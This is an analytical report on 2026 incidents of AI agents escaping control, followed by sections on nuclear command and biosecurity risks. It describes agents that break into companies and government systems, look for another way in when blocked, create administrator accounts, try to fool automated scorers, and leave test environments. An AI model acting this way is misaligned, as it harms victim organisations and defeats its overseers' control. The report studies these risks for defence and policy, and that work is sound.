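Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three companies during cybersecurity tests. In the most detailed case, an agent running on the model Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers download from. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and that the agent used what it gained to enter a security company's infrastructure. The library removed the package.

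TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* attributes some of that summer's incidents partly to configuration mistakes. The models could reach the internet, although their instructions described a simulation. An agent that believes its targets are simulated is less alarming than one that knows they are real, but the harm to the victims is the same.

Meta said in August that one of its models had gone onto the internet by itself and hacked another company, according to the Associated Press story in SHOOTonline's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026).

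The Australian case is in one way more worrying than the Hugging Face case, because nobody had asked the agents to attack anything. Hensley (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets*, summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI's agents made at least four unauthorised attempts to access government and university data systems in May and June while gathering data for ordinary tasks. When a site blocked them, they looked for another way in. On 18 June they got into Australia's Medicare statistics service and opened some non-public files. Attempts to access a university library in New Mexico and an American public data site apparently failed, and officials say a second Australian agency lost no private information.

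The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports no sign of access to patient records. But OpenAI took roughly three months to notify Australia, which has opened a forensic investigation. Transluce, an outside AI research group, also found evidence of these attacks. Nolan's *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (2026) says Transluce's findings suggest that OpenAI's agents may have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange as recently as September.

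On 15 October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced more cases. Several AI companies had told it about agents that reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. The agents had read personal data and confidential business records. None of the organisations had noticed, according to Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*.

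A month later California sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the company admitted it "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing", according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK points out that the figure of over 80 doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

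The lawsuit also describes an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent allegedly left its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened.

Two other attacks are harder to classify because it isn't clear who was running the agents. In September Spain's data protection agency was investigating a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in, found a flaw and reached personal data (Townsend, 2026, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*). The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an agent that the AI company Perplexity blocked, and related attacks that stole cloud credentials from two other companies. Criminals may have sent these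 agents, which would make the attacks misuse rather than loss of control. CERT-In has already found criminals using AI agents to attack Indian companies for money.

### How serious the incidents were

Every incident in which a company lost track of its own agents looks like a deviation, the mildest of the three degrees on Apollo's scale. The next degree starts at about $1.4 billion of damage, far more than the companies or their victims have reported.

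A deviation is also supposed to be easy to contain, but the Hugging Face attack fits that description less well. OpenAI did not work out what the agents had done until twelve days after they reached the internet on 8 July. It then had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and rebuild an entire cluster of computers. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had found material left behind by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to an internal service, so the intrusion could continue without any single agent continuing to run.

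Still, the agents stopped once OpenAI ended their runs. From 8 to 20 July, OpenAI had lost track of what its agents were doing but could have stopped them. In September, the company saw the problem almost at once but was slow to stop it. Both incidents would count as loss of control under the EU Code's literal wording, because OpenAI couldn't reliably direct its models, but neither clearly qualifies if the term requires that people cannot readily stop a system.

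### What the incidents add to the threat model

The incidents are good evidence for the first three steps of the general threat model. Agents did things nobody had asked for, their operators didn't notice in time, and the agents gained access and computing power nobody had meant them to have. The victims were real organisations, which shows that such behaviour isn't limited to artificial tests.

The attack on Hugging Face also provides evidence of coordination between agents. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some of those agents passed parts of the work on. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, but it can't tell how much the coordination helped overall. By 13 July, the agents hadn't found the general way of fooling the scorer that they were looking for.

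These agents pursued an unintended aim for several days and through many obstacles. It had been unclear whether a model would do that. Their aim was narrow, however, and each agent had a reason to pursue it only until its own test ended.

There is much less evidence for the later steps. The agents depended on runs that OpenAI controlled, and the attack faded after the coordinating agents' runs ended. OpenAI found many attempts to deceive automated graders but little sign of attempts to thwart human reviewers. None of the incidents killed anyone or stopped a critical system from working. The Medicare service that the agents entered publishes statistics and doesn't pay for anyone's treatment.

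This doesn't show that the agents would have refrained from causing more severe harm. They had no obvious reason to cause it, since shutting down a hospital would not have helped them pass a test, and METR did not investigate whether they would have done so in other circumstances.

OpenAI argues that its customers are much safer because the models they use run with extra instructions and monitoring. In its own tests, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold under the ChatGPT setup. With a reduction that large, seven attackers might never have found one another. But the Australian incidents happened during ordinary research tasks, so a cyber test is a poor guide to everything an agent might do when a website blocks it.

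People who agree on these facts still draw different lessons. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejects "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blames a culture that puts growth before safety, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). One of METR's investigators, in a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Bonta is right that better monitoring would probably have stopped the attack, but this is less reassuring because the company had already had three warnings and restarted its tests.

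### How good AI systems are at breaking in

Test results suggest that the agents' skill was not due to chance. OpenAI's models have solved 700 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym at least once over many attempts, though this count is a poor guide to how often a single attempt succeeds.

In November OpenAI published results from a system built around an unreleased model that looks for security flaws and writes fixes for them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) reports that in one October run it produced 948 working attacks on Linux, an operating system that many servers use. Each attack would let an ordinary user take full control of a computer, and they cost about $1,279 apiece. An earlier OpenAI model had found just over 24 in June, although the two efforts may have differed in scale. These are the company's own figures, and an intruder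 would first need some access to the computer. But the results suggest that turning limited access into full control is becoming cheap on machines without the latest updates.

Defenders can use the same tools, as OpenAI intends, but organisations still have to install each fix. The number of newly disclosed security flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures reported in The Indian Express.

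Agents often don't need such skill. CERT-In found that the agents in India exploited familiar kinds of weakness, but faster and more thoroughly than human attackers do. *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* adds that they seem to have simply used access that organisations had left exposed. So basic security would have prevented some of these incidents, however capable the models were.

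### Applying the warning indicators

The Institute for Security and Technology proposed a way to track such incidents in February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. The proposal borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts first list indicators, or kinds of behaviour that would suggest a threat is developing. They then look for indications, or documented cases of that behaviour. The Hugging Face attack fits most of the institute's seven indicators at least partly.

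| Indicator | What it covers | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing the wrong goal while appearing to behave | Partly: agents tried to make cheating look like honest work |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get round human control | Yes, through coordination |
| Deception | Causing people to hold false beliefs | Weak: the main target was an automated scorer |
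| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown or correction, hiding errors, expanding abilities without permission | Mixed: agents expanded their access, but some sacrificed their own runs |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or help beyond what people have allowed | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing an aim that worked in training but causes harm in a new situation | Probably: OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating |
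| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing alignment over repeated deployments | No clear evidence: OpenAI had never released the main model |

The framework also has warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (control has broken down and attempts to restore it fail). Level 1 covers behaviour that appears only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 involves widespread incidents in real use, at least three indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

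The attack on Hugging Face is hard to classify because it began in a controlled test and ended in another company's live systems. Level 4 is the best fit, since the attack met every criterion for that level except widespread incidents, and the year's other cases partly meet that one. Level 5 would be too high because, although OpenAI's fixes in early July failed within days, its measures later that month worked.

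The warning level can be no more accurate than the record of incidents. The organisations in India and the three companies that Anthropic's models broke into didn't notice that agents had been in their systems, and found out because the AI companies told them. If California's numbers are right, OpenAI had made public only about a third of the times it lost control of its agents, so analysts who relied on public reports would probably have set the level too low.

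## Could loss of control lead to nuclear war?

None of the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 involved nuclear weapons. A nuclear war would be far worse than any of them, even if RAND is right that some people would survive it. An AI system with a part in the decision to launch could help cause one without breaking into anything. Governments keep many details of that decision secret, but it has roughly five stages: warning, assessment, advice, order and execution. AI is entering some of these stages much faster than others.

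### From warning to launch

Satellites give the first warning by detecting the heat of a rocket launch, and ground radars later pick up the missiles in flight. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American warning systems already do part of this work automatically, though people still interpret the results. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile.

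Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes a Pentagon request to companies for software that would combine radar, satellite images, live video and secret intelligence reports. The software should show results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. Each alert would have a confidence score, and some alerts could go straight into automated workflows. The article is about missile defence rather than nuclear launch, but both depend on identifying what is in the air.

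At the assessment stage, officers decide whether a warning is real and what it means. Agahi suggests that AI could compare the heat from a suspected launch with that from earlier launches, or detect a failed sensor. Advisers then give the leader options. AI already supports intelligence analysis and planning in conventional war, including the American campaign in Iran. But Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now.

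In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch. No nuclear-armed state has announced a plan to give that decision to AI. Communication networks carry the president's order to crews, who check that it is genuine and then launch. According to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officers think AI could help orders arrive quickly and securely. They insist that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons.

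A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a nearby submarine could arrive much sooner. A leader who wanted to respond before it landed might have only a few minutes to decide.

### Delegated authority

A government could give an automated system the authority to launch. The Soviet Union came close to this with Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which it built to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Under certain conditions, Perimeter could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator, so a person remained involved.

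Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Opponents may doubt that a leader who threatens a nuclear strike would risk one in return, but if a computer will launch automatically, the leader can't reconsider. They tested this on more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 citizens. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* describes the scenario, in which Russia attacks Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. Some participants read that people controlled the strike, and others that an automated system did. With the automated threat, citizens were over 13 percent more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and the politicians were about 9 percent more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence. Most participants didn't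 change their position.

These are moderate effects in a hypothetical scenario, but they suggest a motive for delegation. But the threat is convincing only if the leader can't call off the strike, so a government that built such a system would deliberately give up control. A false alarm could then start a war that nobody wanted.

An automated launch system could start a nuclear war if people lost control of it, which is a strong reason not to build one. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command, though it doesn't say that a machine would carry out the strike. A state is most tempted to hand the decision to a machine when it fears losing its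 leaders in a surprise attack, as the Soviet Union did.

### Unauthorised access

To launch a nuclear weapon without authorisation, an AI system would have to take control of launch equipment or send an order that crews accepted as genuine. Governments try to prevent this by keeping the most sensitive equipment off the internet, requiring secret codes, and making sure that no one person can launch a weapon alone. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had days to attack servers they could reach online, so their success is weak evidence that they could get past these barriers.

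Isolating computers from the internet does not always protect them. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control computers were isolated in this way. It probably got in on an infected USB drive. But breaking machines is much easier than producing a valid launch order.

An intruder might find it easier to cut communications or put false data into a warning system than to launch a missile, but either might convince a leader that an attack had begun. In October 2010, a hardware fault disrupted the US Air Force's contact with 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming for most of an hour. It happened in peacetime and nobody mistook it for the start of a war, but the same fault could have been much more alarming during a crisis with Russia.

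### Misleading the people who decide

Misleading the people who decide whether to launch looks like the most plausible of the three routes, because it requires neither launch codes nor a government willing to delegate the decision. Codes and two-person rules protect against a fake order, but not against a genuine order from a leader who has been misled, because two officers with the right codes would carry it out as trained.

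An AI warning model might mislead leaders by mistaking something harmless for a missile, and an AI-written summary might do so by leaving out an analyst's doubts. An escaped agent could also plant false reports, though it would have to get them past people who check sources. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that using AI throughout nuclear command may give leaders false confidence in what they think they know, which could happen without anyone intending it.

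In nuclear command, a lack of time could turn a fault in a warning model from an ordinary malfunction into a loss of control. People might need days to find and correct the fault, but a leader might have ten minutes to decide how to respond.

### What Petrov added in 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet computers reported that American missiles were on their way. The alert was at the system's highest confidence level, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report it up the chain of command immediately. Instead, he correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as a missile.

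The Irregular Warfare Center, part of the US Defense Department, thinks a retaliatory strike would almost certainly have followed if Petrov had passed on the warning. This probably overstates the risk, since his superiors would still have had to decide, and ground radars would not have found any missiles. But he did keep a false alarm from reaching anxious leaders at a very tense time.

Petrov later said he had expected a real attack to involve far more than the five missiles the computers reported. He also distrusted the system, which was new. His judgement therefore drew on an idea of how a nuclear war would start, which wasn't in the satellite data. Agahi similarly argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat.

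Software trained to recognise sunlight on clouds might have prevented the 1983 false alarm. Human judgement is hardly a dependable safeguard, since another officer might have followed the procedure. But the next false alarm may come from something the software's developers haven't thought of.

Fewer false alarms would still leave a problem. Suppose a real attack comes on 1 day in 100,000, and a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks but also raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. The chance that a given alarm is real is

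(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.001) ≈ 1 percent

If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, the chance that an alarm was real would rise to about 9 percent. (These figures are illustrative, and an attack would be more likely during a crisis.) Most alarms would still be false, but an officer might go 27 years without seeing a false alarm, and would probably be much readier than Petrov was to believe the next alarm.

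### When a human in the loop becomes a formality

Experiments on automated advice give some reason to expect this. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues asked volunteers to do a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, the volunteers using it were more likely to miss the problem than those working without it. They also followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Nuclear officers have more training and far more reason to be careful, so the effect may not be the same size for them.

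During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had very little time to decide and shot the jet down, killing both airmen. The crew was in the loop but had little chance to find out that the system was wrong.

Agahi cites a more recent example, the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people. She presents it as a warning against relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The American military was using AI to find targets in that war, but that alone doesn't show how much AI contributed to the mistake.

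The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* asks what human control means if leaders depend on AI assessments or need AI to keep up with fast-moving events. If AI software identified the missiles, estimated their targets and helped write the options, a president with six minutes to choose between three options would still make a real decision, but might have no way to question any of the software's work.

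Combining data in one system could make this worse. The United States looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar, so that a fault in one can't pass for an attack by itself. If the same AI model interprets both and gives officers one confidence score, an error in the model could affect both checks and make the sensors appear to agree. Officers could avoid this by keeping a direct view of each sensor's data, but they would need time to check it.

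### Language models as national leaders

Several researchers have tested how language models handle a nuclear crisis. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the decision-makers of invented nations, with options ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear strikes were rare.

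They were much more common in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

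At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning an attack on the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme action, and a random accident that Payne had built into the game escalated it to all-out war. No model made a concession. When one took an action at the nuclear level, its opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

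The rules help to explain these results. The side that escalated further in a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Using nuclear weapons was therefore often a good move, and no real people suffered the consequences. But the rules don't explain everything, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 percent of its games without a deadline, but in every game with one.

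In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice on separate decisions instead of running a game. They used 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, varied details such as the country, and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. About half of the scenarios concerned a crisis or conflict. In those, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, and the share of answers recommending either nuclear use or a nuclear threat ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

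The gap between 95 percent and 2 percent is smaller than it looks, because Payne's figure is a share of games while Jensen and colleagues' is a share of answers. An average game in Payne's study had about 16 turns, in which the two sides made about 31 decisions in total. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules, the pressure of a continuing contest and the choice of models.

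The models' advice was unstable, which may be the most useful finding for real nuclear command. In the crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43 percent of questions. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. More consistent advice is not necessarily more restrained, however, since Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often.

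The language a model reasons in can affect whether it launches a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models on a board game in which one side could destroy a defenceless opponent. When Claude Sonnet was already winning, it launched in 93 percent of runs if told to reason in English and 37 percent if told to reason in Japanese, with the prompt in English both times. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. The game ruled out retaliation and made launching a certain win, so these rates are a poor guide to a real crisis, though the large change caused by one instruction is harder to dismiss.

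These experiments show that a model's restraint in one test is weak evidence of restraint in another. A ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have been badly misled about how it behaves with one. The experiments don't show what a government would do. The models had no staff, allies or secret intelligence, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. The experiments also didn't test whether a leader would follow a model's advice, which is the most important question if AI is only an adviser.

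### How far the safeguards protect against an AI-caused launch

The argument that present safeguards rule out an AI-caused launch is strong for the two more direct routes. The most sensitive equipment is isolated, crews work in pairs, and most nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, accept the principle of human control. An escaped AI system would have to defeat several very different protections at once.

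These protections could weaken. The United States is modernising its nuclear command, and new equipment with more connections would give an intruder more ways in. Policies on human control are also vague. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) notes that states have no shared definition of "human control" or of a human "in" or "on" the loop. Someone in the loop usually has to approve an action, while someone on the loop only supervises and can step in to stop it. A person who has seconds to stop a process has much less control than one who must start it, but a loosely worded promise of human control could allow either arrangement.

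The argument that shorter decision times undermine the safeguards is partly right. AI doesn't make missiles fly faster, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* says that quicker warning could give leaders more time. It also warns that AI may get better at finding other countries' nuclear forces. A government that feared losing its weapons in a first strike would feel more pressure to use them early. For now, missile submarines are hard to find, so a country that has them can wait out a doubtful warning and still retaliate if it proves true. The shortest deadlines are therefore partly a policy choice, and governments could extend them without solving any problem in AI.

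Present safeguards make it very unlikely that an AI system could launch nuclear weapons by itself. They do much less to prevent people from ordering a launch because an AI system has misled them. Time pressure makes this risk much worse because it removes the chance to check the system's output. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025) reports concern among its science advisers that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient.

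The organisation wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct regular, independent "fail-safe" reviews of the ways its weapons might be used by accident or without authorisation. With AI involved, reviewers could no longer assume that systems mostly behave as designed. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards. One test would be to give officers false AI warnings during exercises, without telling them in advance, and count how many they reject in the time a real crisis would allow.

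## Could loss of control lead to a pandemic?

Nuclear weapons already exist, so one mistaken order could start a war. Anyone who wanted to start a pandemic would usually have to make or obtain a pathogen first, which takes weeks or months of physical work. Warnings about AI and biology often merge the claim that AI helps people misuse biology with the claim that an AI system outside human control could itself cause an outbreak.

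Nearly all the evidence concerns the first claim. It supports the second only if an AI system could manage without those people or find others to replace them. The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask whether a proposal assumes the actor is a human, a human working with AI, or an AI system. This matters because each case needs different safeguards. A chatbot that refuses to answer dangerous questions may hinder a terrorist, but refusals offer no protection if the model itself has the harmful aim. An escaped system would not obey a treaty banning AI-made biological weapons either.

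### What an AI system would need at each stage

A deliberate outbreak has roughly four stages: design, acquisition, production and release. An AI system could probably do the most by itself at the design stage, because much of that work happens on computers. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that agents can increasingly carry out some biological design work on their own. But an AI system would still need laboratory tests to find out whether a design works.

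The system would need suppliers willing to sell it materials and equipment, and suppliers usually want to know who the customer is. Production requires skilled people or an automated laboratory that accepts instructions over a network, and release requires a person or machine in the right place.

An accident could skip some of these stages. Suppose a laboratory that already studies dangerous viruses lets an AI agent schedule experiments and control some of the equipment. If training had rewarded the agent for finishing quickly, it might override a safety check, much as OpenAI's agents ignored the limits of their test. A virus could then infect a staff member, even though neither the laboratory nor the agent was trying to cause an outbreak.

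No such accident seems to have happened, and AI research agents still work under human supervision, as Jedlička (2026) notes in *Quo Vadis?*. But the barriers to a deliberate attack would do little to prevent such an accident, since the laboratory would already have the virus, the equipment and the staff.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally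 block dangerous requests.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled how a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. On the study's main measure, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily explain a difference that small.

This null result doesn't show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

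There were also signs that AI helped. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After seeing how few people finished, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, calls this a positive trend.

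Forecasters and experts had expected AI to help more than it did. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with excellent records. According to Hong and colleagues, respondents predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it.

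One reason for the gap may be that novices couldn't tell when a model was wrong. The models often gave incorrect answers on one of the hardest tasks. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

### Computer tests and newer models

AI helps novices much more with work they can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than the internet group.

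This figure and the 1.4 from the laboratory trial measure different things, so their ratio means little. Comparing results for a single model is more useful. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The novices in the laboratory trial could also use o3, but hardly any of them finished the core tasks.

The models in that trial are now more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis that rates hands-on skill as a smaller barrier than such trials suggest. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) states that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance across the whole process of engineering a pathogen. That may be true, but the trial shows that people with guidance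 can still fail. A real attacker would also have to obtain the materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial left out.

### How Anthropic rated its 2026 models

Anthropic rates its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain known weapons and use them to cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches the second, CB-2, if it could give a well-resourced team the rare expertise needed to design and use a novel weapon.

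In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had given Mythos 5 the same rating in June, though it was less sure than with earlier models and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged, again with some uncertainty, that Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make such weapons.

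MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for a later model, Mythos 5.1, points out that Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 depends heavily on tests that people have to run. These can be more realistic than automated tests, but they are harder to repeat for every new model. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a rating that lets it sell the model, although it has not declared its models harmless.

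The CB-1 rating is a good reason to worry about misuse. Lee (2026) reports in *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* that Anthropic caught researchers using Claude to try to make viruses more dangerous, and that some tried to hide the purpose of their work. People with scientific training may therefore be a more immediate concern than the novices in the trial.

Both thresholds assume that a person wants the weapon and does the physical work. An escaped model would have the same knowledge, but the ratings don't measure whether it could get anyone to act on that knowledge.

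### AI-designed viruses and laboratory robots

Researchers have used AI models trained on DNA to design complete genomes for a small virus that infects bacteria, not people. Chan and colleagues report that 16 of the resulting viruses worked in laboratory tests and differed substantially from known ones. The result matters because earlier AI systems had mostly designed single proteins or genes rather than whole genomes.

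The step from there to a dangerous human virus is large. A pathogen has to infect people, spread between them and make them ill, and a new genetic sequence may do none of this. Another group found the working designs were fairly similar to known relatives. Chan and colleagues know of no published case in which AI designed a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested. The developers of one of the models left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, though later work suggests this precaution isn't enough by itself.

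The experiment is some evidence that skilled people could eventually misuse such tools. It is very little evidence of autonomous action, because the models only produce sequences and people ran the laboratory. However, a general-purpose agent could use a design model as one of its tools.

Experiments with laboratory robots are more relevant to loss of control. In tests that Chan and colleagues describe, an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which assembled DNA correctly in three experiments. Another system grew cells about as well as a person does by hand. In both cases, AI directed physical work that trained people once had to do themselves. But people had chosen the task, supplied the materials and built the laboratory.

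### The Munich tabletop exercise

*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes a tabletop exercise that the Nuclear Threat Initiative held at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 to explore how AI could help or harm biology and how to prevent its misuse. The 14 participants discussed how to respond to an invented crisis as it developed. They were senior people from several countries with experience in AI, biotechnology, security and public health, and two worked for a company that sells synthetic DNA.

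In the scenario, an extremist group in a fictional country poses as a biotechnology start-up to buy what it needs. Its members include trained virologists, who use AI design tools to make an existing virus more dangerous. Doctors detect the outbreak in July 2026. Thirteen months later there have been about 857 million cases and 60 million deaths.

These figures follow from the organisers' assumptions that no vaccine or drug works for the first 400 days and that health services then give 4 million vaccine doses a day. At that rate, vaccinating everyone in the world would take more than five years, so the scenario is partly a warning about slow vaccination.

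The participants found the scenario plausible and thought that existing security arrangements could not deal with such threats. None of them wanted to wait and see. They believed that only technically sophisticated groups could carry out such an attack at the time, but that less skilled groups might soon be able to. Among safeguards, they preferred managed access, in which developers check who is using the most powerful biological tools. They were least keen on restricting the tools' training data, because so much of it is already public.

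Their agreement is weak evidence of how likely such an attack is, since the organisers had written a scenario in which the attack succeeded. The participants recalled that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda had both tried to develop biological weapons. Severance and colleagues explain that such groups failed mainly because they lacked scientific expertise or the authorities stopped them. AI could supply some of the expertise, but the authorities would still have a chance to intervene.

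The exercise was about misuse, and its AI tools did what the extremists wanted. Several participants imagined a scenario closer to loss of control, in which a user only describes a goal to a language model, which then directs design tools and robotic laboratories with little human involvement. A person still chooses the goal in that scenario. An AI system that chose the goal itself would still need the extremists' laboratory, skills and front company, or substitutes for them.

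### Whether hired people or remote laboratories could remove the barriers

An AI system with stolen money could try to hire those substitutes. The trial with novices is a poor guide to this route because the system could pay an experienced commercial laboratory. The need for hands-on skill would then be much less of a barrier, and much would depend on whether the laboratory's staff noticed that something was wrong.

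Laboratory staff are better placed than most people to notice if an AI system is deceiving them. They need to know what they are handling for their own safety, so they tend to question a customer who is vague about it. A convincing lie might still deceive some of them. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can get round checks that stop outsiders. An employee deceived by an AI system could do this without meaning to.

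Screening DNA orders is a separate barrier. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each request with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In a study that Chan and colleagues cite, researchers found that screening software did not reliably detect some AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. They disclosed the weakness responsibly, and revised software detected many more. Standards still vary between companies, and customers who make DNA on machines in their own laboratories could avoid these checks unless manufacturers build them into the machines.

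An AI system would have to get past every barrier, as with the six steps of the general threat model, so several imperfect barriers can together give strong protection. They protect less well if they share a fault. For example, companies that use the same screening software would tend to miss the same dangerous orders.

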